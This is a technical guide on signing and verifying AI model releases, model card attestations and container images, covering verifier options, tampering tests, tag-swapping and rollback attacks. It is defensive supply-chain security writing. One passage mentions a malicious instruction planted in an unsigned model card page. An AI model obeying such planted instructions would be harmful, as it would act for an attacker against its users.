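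The customer might not notice. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded the ignored paths, and the verifier can skip the same ones automatically. This spares customers from having to guess the publisher's settings, but it also lets the publisher decide what the customer's check leaves out. Before accepting a new publisher's models, the customer should decode the statement once and read the list. Red Hat gives the command:

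```
cat model.sig | jq .dsseEnvelope.payload -r | base64 -d | jq .
```

By default, the signature excludes Git-related files, such as `.gitattributes` and everything under `.github`. This is usually harmless because programs that load models don't need them.

Extra files are more dangerous. The verifier normally fails if it finds a file that isn't on the signed list, but the option `--ignore_unsigned_files` turns this check off. An attacker could then add a tenth file without changing the other nine. Some loading programs search the folder for optional files by name, such as an adapter (a small set of weights that modifies the model), and would load the new file automatically. sampras343 includes the Go version's form of this option in an example of checking a certificate, and a reader could easily copy it without knowing what it does.

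By default the tool also rejects symbolic links, which point to files stored elsewhere. With `--allow_symlinks` it follows each link and hashes the target file. The result is correct at that moment, but the target may be in a shared folder where more people can change it later. The option is hard to avoid for models in Hugging Face's download cache, which uses links to avoid storing the same file twice. Copying the files into an ordinary folder before the check avoids the problem.

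A verifier can also accept the wrong signer. The keyless command requires the signer's identity and identity provider, and IBM gives its customers both. But the certificate command that Maruseac and colleagues published takes only a root certificate, not a signer's name. If a company's certificate authority has certified ten teams, a model signed by one team can pass as the work of another. The company could use a separate root certificate for model publishing. It could also have the tool print the certificates' fingerprints (digests that identify them) and compare them with the expected ones.

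### Testing the verifier on a tampered model

Correct settings didn't help users of version 1.0.0. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, its command-line program reported success even when verification failed, and exited with the code that means success. Automated pipelines use that code to decide whether to continue, so a pipeline built on 1.0.0 would have deployed the altered chat template. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. The notes for version 0.3.0, an earlier test release, list a fix for a similar bug, to make sure the check stopped when a model failed validation.

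A customer who had tried only genuine models would never have seen the problem, since a broken verifier and a working one both accept those. The customer needs to run the verifier, inside the real pipeline, on copies that ought to fail:

- one with a changed character in the chat template
- one without the licence
- one with an extra file
- one without its signature file
- an intact copy, checked against somebody else's identity

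The pipeline should stop each time but still accept the genuine release. This test takes a few minutes with a small model and is worth repeating after every update, since an update introduced the bug in 1.0.0.

### Where the signature file goes and how others add theirs

By default the tool saves the signature as `model.sig`, and publishers usually distribute it next to the model. Other people may want to add signatures later. Ralph Bean, a Red Hat engineer who posts as ralphbean, follows a model through a typical sequence in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*:

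1. The publisher signs the model and adds attestations about how it was built and what it contains.
2. The hub signs the files it received. Hugging Face had no such feature when Bean wrote.
3. A company's security team downloads the model, checks the existing signatures and signs a summary of its checks.
4. A quality team tests the model and signs the results.
5. The production system checks for the security and quality teams' signatures before it starts the model.

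Each team can put its signature in a separate file, or all of them can add lines to one growing file.

| | Separate files | One growing file |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a signature | Save another file | Append a line |
| Copying the model elsewhere | Copy every signature file | Copy one file |
| Two teams adding at the same time | No conflict | One may overwrite the other |
| Finding a particular signature | Depends on file names, which have no agreed rule | Read each line for its signer and claim |

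ralphbean prefers the growing file. It is tidier, but it creates a trap when it sits in the model's folder. If the hub signs everything in that folder, its manifest includes the digest of the growing file. Then the quality team appends its results, the digest changes and the hub's signature stops passing, although nobody has touched the model. Deleting a line has the same effect, so a company that wants to drop one attestation must also give up the hub's signature.

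Bean therefore argues, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, that a model's signature should not cover attestations made by others. Someone could then remove an attestation unnoticed, so he says customers can require certain attestations from certain signers. This works if the required attestation is favorable, such as a passing result from the quality team. A rule that only rejects models with a failing result does not work, because anyone who wants the model accepted can delete that result.

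ralphbean sees no such problem with separate files, but version 1.1.1 has one. Its verifier rejects any file that isn't in the manifest, so a results file saved in the model's folder makes the publisher's signature fail for the next person who checks it. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed skipping such files by default, recognizing them by name. In April 2026 the proposal was on hold while the maintainers waited for a more general plan for exclusions.

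His companion proposal, *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations*, would have made the tool append signatures to one file, but he closed it that month and moved the work into another proposal. In that version, the tool read only the last line of the file, so a customer looking for the publisher's signature would have got the quality team's instead. A finished version will have to pick the line by signer.

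Until a release settles this, the simplest arrangement is to keep all signature files in a folder outside the model folder and give the verifier the path to the relevant one. Container registries can store signatures separately and link them to the model, as the section on containers explains.

The quality team also needs the root digest to identify the model it tested. Version 1.1.1 has no command to print the digest, though securesign's copy does. The team can instead verify the publisher's signature file and take the digest from it. If the team computes its own digest with different settings, such as hashing in 1 GB pieces, it will get a different root digest for identical files, and nobody will be able to match its results to the release.

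A hub could spare publishers most of this work. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, that signed each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers didn't have to change anything, which is an advantage because few sign today. But OpenSSF goes too far in concluding that users know nobody has tampered with what they download. The hub also signs files that someone altered before the upload. And because the hub vouches for the uploader's identity, an intruder with enough control over it could sign as any user. Publishers can protect against both problems by signing their models before the upload with a key the hub never holds.

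### How NVIDIA signs its catalogue

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to offer this. It signs each version just before publication, after training, optimization and packaging, so a model altered during those earlier stages would still receive a valid signature. Signed models carry a "Signed" badge on the website, but the badge is only an image on a page that NVIDIA controls, so the signature protects customers only if they verify it.

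NVIDIA uses a certificate instead of keyless signing. The customer downloads the model, a signature file named `result.sigstore` and NVIDIA's public certificate, each with its own command, and then runs a check in the form that NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives:

```
model_signing verify certificate ./model/example-8b \
  --signature ./signatures/example-8b/result.sigstore \
  --certificate_chain cert.pem \
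  --allow_symlinks
```

Without the word `certificate`, which NVIDIA's original announcement left out, version 1.1.1 assumes a Sigstore signature. The certificate and the model both come from NGC servers, so it is safer to save the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA through a separate channel and reuse it.

NVIDIA's ready-made containers, called NIM, download their own model files and compare them with checksums, but customers have to check the signature themselves. They first have to find out which model version the container uses by looking up a 64-character profile ID in a file inside it. Following NVIDIA's instructions, they then download that version into a separate folder and verify it there. This shows that NVIDIA signed the version in the catalogue, but it doesn't directly check the copy that the container downloaded and is running.

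NVIDIA also signs models that other companies made, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match what Meta released. To check that they match, a customer needs a signature or a list of digests from Meta.

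## Signing the model card

The publisher is more likely to change the model card after publication than any of the other eight files in the example release. The weights stay the same, but the publisher may find a mistake in a test score or learn of a new weakness. Outsiders may also test the model and want to publish their own results. A publisher can sign a card in at least five ways, which differ mainly in what happens when the card changes.

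### Prose and structured fields

A card usually describes the model's intended use, how the publisher tested it, its scores and its limitations. Many cards omit much of this. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for programs that write cards, cites an earlier analysis in which evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that 67% had a card and that the median card was 238 words long.

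On Hugging Face, a model card is a `README.md` file with labelled fields for software at the top and prose for people below. A card might give a model's score on a question-answering test twice, as `84.0` in a field and as 84% in a sentence. A signature over the file covers both but doesn't show that they agree. If the publisher corrected the sentence but not the field and signed the file again, the new signature would pass and software would still read the wrong score.

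*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes generating the prose from the fields. The release pipeline fills in a JSON file, checks it against a schema (a list of the required fields and their types), signs it, labels it with the release's version and converts it into a readable page. The page then matches the JSON, but only the JSON is signed. Someone who can edit the page could add a malicious instruction like the one in the fake Privacy Filter card, and the JSON would still pass verification. The publisher should sign the page too, or the reader's software should build the page from the signed JSON.

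Software can also rewrite structured fields without changing their meaning. `{"test":"QA","score":"84.0"}` and `{"score":"84.0","test":"QA"}` contain the same information but have different digests, so a signature made for one fails on the other. *Cartograph* (2026), a system that signs descriptions of tools for AI agents, puts each description into a standard form before signing it by sorting the field names, removing optional spaces and encoding the text as UTF-8. The DSSE envelope that `model_signing` uses avoids the problem by storing the exact bytes the publisher signed.

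### Listing the card among the signed files

The simplest method is to sign the card along with the release's other files. `model_signing` does this by default. In the sample signature file, the `README.md` line holds the card's digest. The publisher does no extra work, and a customer who verifies the release will detect any change to the card. But many people read a card on the hub's website before they download anything, so the check comes too late for them.

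This method also makes the release's root digest depend on the card, so correcting a typo in the card changes the digest even though the weights are the same. The card can't contain the root digest of its own release, because adding the digest to the card would change the digest.

### Putting card fields in the signed statement

The publisher could instead write the card's fields into the predicate of the signed statement, next to the list of files:

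```
"predicate": {
  "resources": [ … ],
  "model_card": { "version": 1, "test": "Example QA", "score": "84.0" }
}
```

A program could then read the score from the signature file without searching through prose. CoSAI suggests this as a possible extension, and Red Hat describes the format as flexible enough to hold anything in a model card. But the released tool does not have this feature. Sigstore presents it as an idea for the future in the documentation for version 1.1.1, and OpenSSF (2025) lists an optional section for custom fields with the note "future support coming".

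One of the developers, ralphbean, argues against expanding the predicate to hold information that separate attestations can represent better. In a July episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind the format, said that a signature file could still hold only one predicate, so a model with a long history might need tens of signature and attestation files. His group plans to put all of them into one file in version 2, which is also meant to cover model cards.

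The group had not settled the design by then. Its first proposal was a growing file of signatures, and one problem was that some tools would not understand every predicate. Whatever the group chooses, it seems better to put the card's fields and the list of files in separate statements. If they share one, the publisher has to sign the whole list again to correct one number in the card.

### Issuing the card as a separate attestation

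A separate attestation has the model's digest as its subject and the card as its predicate. The publisher first signs the other eight files without the card, which gives a root digest that stays the same when the card changes. In this example it begins with `35ad`:

```
{
  "subject": [ { "name": "example-8b", "digest": { "sha256": "35ad…" } } ],
  "predicateType": "https://publisher.example/model-card/v1",
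  "predicate": {
    "card_version": 1,
    "card_file": { "sha256": "e02a…" },
    "results": [ { "test": "Example QA", "score": "84.0" } ]
  }
}
```

The digest under `card_file` covers the prose, and software can read the score. Publishers can already make such attestations with Cosign, which has several common predicate types built in and a generic one for other data. According to Sigstore's *Cosign Generic Predicate Specification*, the generic type holds the raw data as base64 text, so a publisher could put the whole card in it. But it doesn't define any card fields, so the customer's software has to know what the publisher called them.

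Leaving `README.md` out of the model's manifest lets anyone alter the card unnoticed, unless customers also require a valid card attestation from the publisher.

### Using a bill-of-materials format

CycloneDX and SPDX are standard formats for listing what a piece of software contains. Both now have fields for AI models, so a publisher can use them for an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) that includes card data. CycloneDX has a `modelCard` section:

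```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:…",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [ {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "example-8b",
    "modelCard": {
      "quantitativeAnalysis": {
        "performanceMetrics": [ { "type": "accuracy", "value": "84.0" } ]
      }
    }
  } ]
}
```

SPDX 3.0 has similar fields for test metrics, limitations and information about training. The publisher signs either file as the predicate of an attestation that identifies the model by digest. Cosign accepts both formats. In the layout ralphbean describes, the publisher's signed SPDX file is stored beside the model as `model.spdx.sigstore.json`.

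Existing inventory tools can read the file, unlike a homemade predicate. The file's standard fields suit a score or a dataset name better than a paragraph about when not to use the model, so the publisher should still sign the prose model card.

OpenSSF would like every step of training to produce signed statements, which another of its projects, GUAC, could then combine to generate the AI-BOM automatically, so publishers wouldn't have to fill in spreadsheets by hand. GUAC could also use the statements to find every model trained on a dataset that was later withdrawn. However, few training pipelines sign each step today.

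### Issuing the card as a verifiable credential

A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims in a format originally designed for things like digital identity documents. The issuer signs it, a holder keeps it and a verifier checks it. For the example card, the main parts would be:

```
{
  "issuer": "did:web:publisher.example",
  "credentialSubject": { "modelDigest": "35ad…", "score": "84.0" },
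  "credentialStatus": { where to check for revocation },
  "proof": { signature }
}
```

Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*, built a system of this kind. It took the model's name, version and overview from Google's Model Card Toolkit, and the publisher typed in details of the training data and the people involved. The publisher then signed the result as a credential and issued it to a program that represented the model. A doctor, for example, could open a web page that requested the credential from this program and checked it.

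Each dataset could have its own credential. If somebody found that a dataset was biased, the issuer could revoke its credential, and anyone who then looked up a model trained on that dataset would see a warning. A blockchain stored the list of revoked credentials.

Most publishers will not want to run this much infrastructure, because the program that represents the model has to stay online for as long as anyone might check the card. With the `did:web` identifiers that Barclay and colleagues discuss, the issuer also publishes its public key on its website, so an attacker who controls the site can replace the key, much as the Linux Mint attackers replaced the checksum.

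### Correcting a test score

Suppose the publisher finds, two months after the release, that its test script counted blank answers as correct and the true score is 81%, not 84%. The publisher corrects the card and signs the new version, but doesn't change the other eight files. For every method except the first, the table assumes that the model's manifest omits the card.

| Method | What the correction breaks | What still passes | How a reader can tell which card is newer |
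|---|---|---|---|
| Card in the manifest | The old signature fails on the new card, and other people's attestations no longer match the root digest | The old nine files with their old signature | The publisher's release number |
| Fields in the signed statement | Nothing | The old signature file, with the old score | A version number among the fields |
| Separate attestation | Nothing | The old attestation | A version number in the predicate |
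| CycloneDX or SPDX file | Nothing | The old file | In CycloneDX, the same serial number with a higher version |
| Verifiable credential | The old credential, once the publisher revokes it | The signature on the model files | An online check for revocation |

Signing the release again takes little computation. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30 GB repository of Llama-3.1-8B in about 1.5 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. They offer such timings to answer the objection that signing takes too much computation to be practical. The largest model they tried, Llama-3.1-405B, took 32 minutes. Signing a card alone takes almost no time, whatever the size of the model. In *Cartograph*, signing 22 tool descriptions took less than 50 milliseconds.

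Losing attestations is a bigger problem. If an outside laboratory signed a test result for the old root digest, the result no longer matches the release, even though the model it tested hasn't changed. Either the laboratory has to reissue the result or customers have to work out for themselves that only the card changed. This is a good reason to sign the card separately if outsiders will test the model.

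Cards are also open to rollback attacks. A hub can keep serving the 84% card with its genuine signature and withhold the correction. Version numbers and signing times help only a reader who has both cards. If the publisher signs through Sigstore, the public log shows that it signed something later, but the reader still has to get the new card from another source.

To limit how long others can hide a correction to the card, the publisher could post a short signed notice at a fixed address, giving the current card's digest and an expiry date one week away. If customers' software rejects expired notices, nobody without the publisher's key can hide a correction for more than a week. But the publisher must sign a new notice every week for as long as customers use the model. Revoking a credential achieves much the same, provided that customers' software checks the revocation list and rejects the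 card if it can't reach the list.

### Signatures on false claims

The 84% score was wrong from the start, but its signature passed every check, and would have even if the publisher had invented the score. The signature does make the false claim harder for the publisher to deny making. With a trustworthy timestamp, the old attestation shows that the publisher reported a score of 84% for this exact model on a certain date.

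Cards are often weakest on the subject that outsiders find hardest to check. Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that they tend to be vaguer about training data, preprocessing and hardware than about intended use and test results. Even an honest publisher may want to keep its training data secret. The researchers therefore propose a way for the publisher to answer questions about individual items without publishing the rest:

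1. For each item in the training data, the publisher uses a secret key to calculate a position that looks random to outsiders.
2. At that position it stores a hash of the item combined with a random number, which keeps the item hidden.
3. It combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root hash. It publishes the root and a public key, for example in the AI-BOM.
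4. When a novelist asks whether the data includes a certain text, the publisher proves which position belongs to that text. It then supplies the few hashes needed to show that the root includes the text there, or that the position is empty.

In their test, preparing 100 million items took 96 seconds, and producing or checking an answer took tens of microseconds. However, the method matches only exact items, so if the publisher trained on the novelist's text with one comma removed, it could truthfully prove that the original was not on the list.

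The list may also differ from the data the publisher used. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs mean little until someone confirms that the two match. They suggest letting a trusted party such as a regulator inspect the data, using a cryptographic proof of the training run, or training inside protected hardware.

### Measuring claims in protected hardware

Protected hardware can replace some of a publisher's claims with measurements. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, use a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the computer's owner and operating system can't interfere with. Their prototype runs on Intel's version, SGX. To confirm a test score, it works as follows:

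1. The publisher loads a test program into the protected area. The processor records a hash of the program and the software libraries it uses.
2. The program reads the model and the test set, hashing them as it loads them, so that nobody can swap a file between the hash and the test.
3. It runs the test and calculates the share of correct answers.
4. It writes a piece of card metadata with the model's hash, the test set's hash and the score. The hardware signs a hash of this output together with the hash of the program.
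5. The reader's software checks the signature against Intel's certificates and looks up the program in a list of approved test programs. The list also shows which card fields each program may fill.

The software then combines several of these pieces into one card. Scores must be text because different programs might round decimal numbers differently and cause a false mismatch.

The publisher could still choose a misleading test, but it could not run the approved program and report 84% when the result was 81%. The researchers applied the same approach to the make-up of a training set, to a training run and to individual answers from a model.

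| Claim | Added time | Added time as a share of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the training data | 36 ms to 1.14 s | 0.36% to 2.05% |
| Training run | 24 ms to 1.39 s | At most 0.32% |
| Test accuracy | 33 ms to 1.27 s | At most 0.35% |
| One answer from the model | 29 ms to 127 ms | 40% to 3,955% |

The overhead of signing single answers looks high because these small models answer in milliseconds, while each hardware signature takes about 30 milliseconds. The researchers reduced it by having the hardware certify an ordinary signing key once, then using that key to sign each answer. Their table lists the resulting overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times beside those figures give 17% to 117%.

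The low percentages for the other claims leave out a lot of computing time. Duddu and colleagues compare their system with the same task already running inside protected hardware, so they don't count any slowdown from moving it there. Some tasks were slow to begin with. Testing a 2-million-parameter model on 12,500 film reviews took 107 minutes, and training it took about 59 hours.

Their largest model had 14.7 million parameters, and the example release has more than 500 times as many. Hashing the release's 16 GB at the speed they measured would take a manageable two minutes or so, but running the test on an ordinary processor might be impractical. The researchers planned to add support for NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor with its own protected mode, but had not tested it.

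The hardware can't verify some claims, such as whether the people in a dataset gave consent or whether a test suits a hospital. For these, the researchers rely on signed certificates from organizations that the reader trusts. The hardware also shows only which program ran, not that the program was correct. If somebody approved a script that counts blank answers as correct, it would produce a wrong score with a valid hardware signature. A publisher can also run twenty tests and publish only the best three. Finally, an attacker who extracts the processor's signing key can forge results, a problem the researchers leave to the manufacturer.

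Work on model signing is moving toward signed evaluations that don't require special hardware. In July 2026, OpenSSF gave a model's score on a dataset as an example of what version 2 of its format should hold. Anyone reading a signed score has to trust the person who ran the test. Running the test on protected hardware shifts part of that trust to the processor's manufacturer and to whoever approved the test program.

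### Signed test results from outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can download the example release, test it and sign the result without the publisher's cooperation. This gives customers a second opinion on the card, though they still have to judge whether the evaluator is competent and ask who paid for the work.

A bare statement that the model scored 81% would be of little use, since small changes in the method can move the score. A usable result looks more like this:

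```
{
  "subject": [ { "name": "example-8b", "digest": { "sha256": "35ad…" } } ],
  "predicateType": "https://evaluator.example/test-result/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "test_set": { "name": "Example QA", "version": "2.1",
                  "sha256": "90be…", "questions": 1000 },
    "test_program": { "sha256": "c4f2…" },
    "settings": { "examples_in_prompt": 5, "temperature": "0",
                  "weights": "16-bit", "runs": 1 },
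    "result": { "correct": 810, "score": "81.0" },
    "tested_on": "2026-11-20"
  }
}
```

- **Model:** The digest should cover the tokenizer, chat template and configuration as well as the weights, because all of them affect the answers. It should leave out the card, so that the result survives a correction to the card.
- **Test set:** Test authors remove faulty questions and add new ones, so the name alone is ambiguous. The digest settles which version the evaluator used, and the evaluator can publish it even if the questions are secret.
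- **Test program and settings:** The program determines what counts as a correct answer, which is where the publisher went wrong. The settings include the number of worked examples in the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.
- **Number of questions:** With 1,000 questions and a score of 81%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points either way. A rival model that scored 82% on the same test isn't clearly better.
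- **Date:** A reader needs the date to judge whether a later discovery, such as copies of the questions in common training data, casts doubt on the result.

Hugging Face has offered a service of this kind. Duddu and colleagues describe it as a utility that computes certain metrics for a publisher's model and signs them. It can sign only metrics that the certifier can compute, and the publisher has to hand over the model, which may be a problem if the model is confidential.

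A company can also write its own card for a model it uses. *Cartograph* applies this approach to agent tools. The company that deploys a tool has a language model write the description and then signs it, so a malicious tool publisher can't write it directly. However, the company also signs any mistakes the language model makes. For the example release, the company could have a member of staff check the draft card against its own test results before signing.

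## Signing containers that hold models or serve them

The example company runs the release from a container. The publisher's signature covers the nine model files but not the software that loads them. A container registry, the server that machines fetch images from, can hold two kinds of package that need signing. A serving image contains the operating system files and the program that answers requests. A model artifact contains only the model files, packed in the registry's format, and can't run on its own. The company has so far put everything into one image.

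### Layers, manifests, digests and tags

Image layers are archives of files, which the container software unpacks on top of one another to build a file system. A configuration file holds settings such as the command to run at start-up. The image's manifest lists the configuration and every layer, with the size and hash, or digest, of each. The image's own digest is the hash of this manifest, and Docker identifies models the same way. Changing one byte in a layer changes the layer's digest, and therefore the manifest and the image's digest.

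A signature on the image's digest therefore covers everything in the image. Signing time barely depends on the image's size, because the program that uploaded the image has already hashed the layers.

A tag is a name, such as `1.0`, that points to a digest. Anyone with permission to upload can usually point it at a different one, which makes it a bad thing to sign:

1. The build job uploads the serving image as `registry.example/serve:1.0`. Its digest begins with `5d0e`.
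2. An intruder with a stolen upload credential puts a different image, `e9b3`, under the same tag.
3. The signing job runs `cosign sign registry.example/serve:1.0`. Cosign looks up the tag, finds `e9b3` and signs it.

The company has now signed the intruder's image with its own identity. Cosign prints a warning about this risk, and according to the text in Sigstore's *warnings.go*, a future release will stop accepting tags. The build job should pass the signing job the digest of the image it built instead of a tag.

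At deployment, an intruder can also move a tag such as `serve:1.0` to a different image after a server verifies it but before the server downloads the image. The intruder can also carry out a rollback attack by pointing the tag at last year's image. A server avoids both problems if it verifies and downloads the image by its digest, `5d0e`.

### Signing and verifying with Cosign 3

Sigstore had released Cosign 3.1.3 by August 2026. That version predates the fix for the Sigstore flaw that Chainguard disclosed in December 2026, so users need a newer one. With keyless signing, the company signs like this:

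```
IMAGE=registry.example/serve@sha256:5d0e…
cosign sign "$IMAGE"
```

Cosign signs a statement that contains the image's digest and uploads the resulting Sigstore bundle to the registry, along with a small manifest whose `subject` field contains the same digest. This makes the bundle a referrer, a separate artifact that the registry lists when somebody asks what refers to the image.

The server that will run the image checks it with:

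```
cosign verify "$IMAGE" \
  --certificate-identity="$IDENTITY" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer="$PROVIDER"
```

Cosign gets the list of the image's referrers from the registry, downloads the bundles and looks for a valid signature from the expected identity. It also checks that the digest in the signed statement matches the image's digest. Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* documents an option, `--check-claims=false`, that turns off this digest check. With that option set, an attacker could attach the company's genuine signature for one image to a different image, and verification would pass.

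When an image is built for several processor types, its shared digest belongs to an index, a list of separate images for Intel, ARM and so on. If the company signs only the index, a server that pins the ARM image's own digest will find no signature. Running Sigstore's *cosign sign* with the `--recursive` option signs the index and every image on it.

Version 3 changed Cosign's defaults more than its abilities, since version 2.6 already offered the same features as options. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* describes the main ones:

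- **One bundle:** Cosign now saves signatures as Sigstore bundles, as `model_signing` does, so a customer can verify the image offline. With the old format, a full check of the log entry required a connection to the log.
- **Separate trust settings:** A file lists the keys that Cosign should trust. Sigstore can replace a key without making everyone install a new version of the program.
- **Storage as referrers:** Cosign used to save a signature under an extra tag ending in `.sig`, which cluttered the registry's list of images.

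The storage change can break a working system, because older programs look for the `.sig` tag and report that a newly signed image has no signature. A company should update the machines that verify images before those that sign them. Version 3.1 recognizes both formats, and signers can return to the old one with `--new-bundle-format=false` until version 4 removes it. They should switch to the new format before then, because Sigstore has already had to fix a flaw that allowed verification to be bypassed with an old-format bundle.

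Some registries can't list referrers. Artifactory couldn't until version 7.90.1, according to JFrog's *Use Referrers REST API to Discover OCI References*. For registries without this feature, Cosign keeps its own list under a tag made from the image's digest. The Open Container Initiative, which maintains the container format, warns of a race condition in updating this list in *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (2024). If two programs read the list at the same time and each saves it with a new entry, the later save deletes the other program's entry. The signature for the deleted entry stays in the registry, but verifiers won't find it.

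### Notation and cloud signing services

The main alternative to Cosign is Notation, a program from the Notary Project. It uses certificates instead of Sigstore logins, so it suits a company that already runs a certificate authority. The verifier keeps a trust store, which holds the root certificates it accepts, and a trust policy, which sets whose signatures it accepts for which repositories. Notation is easily confused with Notary v1, the service behind an older signing system called Docker Content Trust. Docker is retiring Notary v1 and Docker Content Trust, and reports that fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub, its public registry, still relied on Docker Content Trust.

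Cloud providers can handle signing for their customers. *Simplifying Image Signing with Notary Project and Artifact Signing (GA)* (YiZha, 2026) announced that Microsoft's managed service for Notary Project signatures was generally available. Amazon goes further with a setting, introduced in *Amazon ECR now supports managed container image signing* (AWS, 2025), that makes its registry, ECR, sign every image as it arrives.

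| | Cosign 3 | Notation 1 | Amazon ECR managed signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | A login, a key file or a key in a cloud service | A certificate, with the key in a file or an outside service | AWS holds the keys and certificates |
| Who starts the signing | A person or build job | A person or build job | The registry, on every upload |
| Registries | Most, with its own list where the registry has none | Most, using its own list by default | Amazon ECR |
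| Offline use | Needs the saved image, its bundle and the list of trusted keys | Needs local root certificates; checking for revoked ones takes a connection | As with Notation |

Automatic signing spares developers from handling keys, but it makes the upload credential as valuable as a signing key. ECR signs with the identity of whoever uploads the image, so an intruder with a build job's credential can get a genuine signature for any image they upload. AWS's *Managed signing* suggests using separate rules, up to ten per registry, to limit which repositories each build pipeline can sign. This stops an intruder in one pipeline from signing another team's images, but the intruder can still sign images in the repositories that pipeline is allowed to use.

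Sigstore's instructions for verifying images on a network without internet access start on a connected machine. There, `cosign initialize` fetches the current list of trusted keys, and `cosign save` writes the image and its signatures to a folder. Staff copy the list and the folder to the isolated network, where `cosign verify` checks the folder with the options `--local-image` and `--trusted-root`. If Sigstore later replaces a key, staff need to bring in a new list before they can verify newer images.

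### Three ways to pack the weights

The company can keep the weights in the serving image, put them in an image of their own or pack them as a model artifact. ModelPack is an open specification for such artifacts, hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). Under it, each of the nine files in the example release can become one layer:

```
{
  "artifactType": "application/vnd.cncf.model.manifest.v1+json",
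  "config": { … },
  "layers": [
    { "mediaType": "application/vnd.cncf.model.weight.v1.raw",
      "digest": "sha256:b893…", "size": 4000000000 },
    … eight more files
  ]
}
```

The word `raw` means that the layer is the file itself, not an archive containing it. The digest `b893…` is therefore the same as the one for that weight file in the publisher's OMS signature, provided the publisher hashed whole files with SHA-256. After checking that signature, the company can compare all nine digests in it with those in the registry without downloading 16 GB.

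In *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*, Qi, Zhang and Zhou (2026) build such an artifact with a program called `modctl`, which packs the files specified in a text file. Their sample text file has lines for weights, Python code and two configuration files, but none that would match a separate chat template. Anyone who adapts the sample should count the artifact's layers afterwards, because the serving program might use a different template if the chat template is missing.

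Docker has its own model format, but its tools can now also produce ModelPack artifacts with the option `--format=cncf` (CNCF, *Advancing AI Model Interoperability with Docker and ModelPack*, 2026). The two formats label a model's parts differently in the manifest, so converting a model changes its digest, and someone has to sign it again even if every file is the same.

Now suppose that the serving software takes up 5 GB and the company installs a security update. The weights stay the same.

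| Where the weights are | Each server downloads | The company signs again |
|---|---|---|
| In the serving image, with the weight layer reused | Up to 5 GB | The combined image |
| In the serving image, with the weight layer rebuilt | Up to 21 GB | The combined image |
| In a separate image | Up to 5 GB | The serving image |
| In a ModelPack artifact | Up to 5 GB | The serving image |

A server skips any layer it already has. But an ordinary layer is an archive that also records when each file last changed, so rebuilding it can produce a new digest for identical weights. With 20 servers, this adds 320 GB of downloads. ModelPack's raw layers don't contain these dates. They are also uncompressed. Compression is slow and, according to Docker, hardly shrinks model weights.

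With a combined image, each software update also changes the digest that identifies the model, so outside test results that cite the old digest no longer match, as happens when a model card in the manifest is corrected. Packaging the model and software separately keeps the model's digest the same across software updates, but then no single signature shows that the company approved this model with this version of the software. Somebody could pair the current model with an old serving image, and both signatures would still verify. The deployment file should therefore pin both digests.

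Separate packages used to be awkward because the server needed a way to fetch the model. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers on many machines, can now mount an image or artifact as a read-only folder. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024) lists the feature as stable since version 1.36:

```
volumes:
  - name: model
    image:
      reference: registry.example/example-8b@sha256:a1f0…
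```

Qi and colleagues refer to both the serving image and the model by tag in their sample deployment file. Anyone who copies it should replace the tags with digests.

### Adding attestations without changing the digest

Suppose the company's quality team tests the model artifact `a1f0` and adds its results as a tenth layer. This adds an entry to the manifest, which changes the artifact's digest to `c27e`. The publisher's signature on `a1f0` doesn't apply to `c27e`, and servers that pinned `a1f0` keep downloading the version without the results. If the security team then adds a scan report, the digest changes again.

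A referrer avoids this. The team uploads its signed results as a separate artifact with `a1f0` in the `subject` field. The model's digest stays the same, and anyone can list the results by asking the registry what refers to `a1f0`. ralphbean recommends this for all signatures and attestations of models in container registries, including the publisher's OMS signature:

```
oras attach \
  --artifact-type=application/vnd.dev.sigstore.bundle.v0.3+json \
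  registry.example/example-8b@sha256:a1f0… model.sig
```

ORAS is a general program for handling registry artifacts. The command links the signature file to the model but doesn't make the file a signature on `a1f0`. The OMS statement contains the root digest that `model_signing` computed, which differs from the registry's digest for the same files. Because `cosign verify` requires a statement about `a1f0`, the customer has to download the files and check them with `model_signing`.

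The link between an artifact and an image proves nothing, because anyone with permission to upload can attach an artifact to any image. A program that reads test results from referrers needs to check who signed each result and which digest the signed statement contains.

### Copying an image without its referrers

Companies often copy an approved image from a test registry to a production registry. A plain copy takes the manifest and the layers but can leave the referrers behind. The command `oras discover` shows the difference (with labels added here):

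```
test.example/serve@sha256:5d0e…
└── application/vnd.dev.sigstore.bundle.v0.3+json
    ├── sha256:b6c6…   signature
    ├── sha256:d7e8…   build provenance
    └── sha256:2f41…   scan result

production.example/serve@sha256:5d0e…
```

An image copied to a production registry without its signature has the right digest and runs normally, but a server that requires a signature will refuse it. Saurabh_Pilankar (2025) reported losing signatures this way when importing images from one Azure registry to another, in *How to transfer/import Docker images signed with Notation from one container registry*. Staff under pressure to restore a service may turn off the check instead of looking for the missing signature.

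ORAS copies referrers too if the user adds `-r`:

```
oras cp -r test.example/serve@sha256:5d0e… production.example/serve
```

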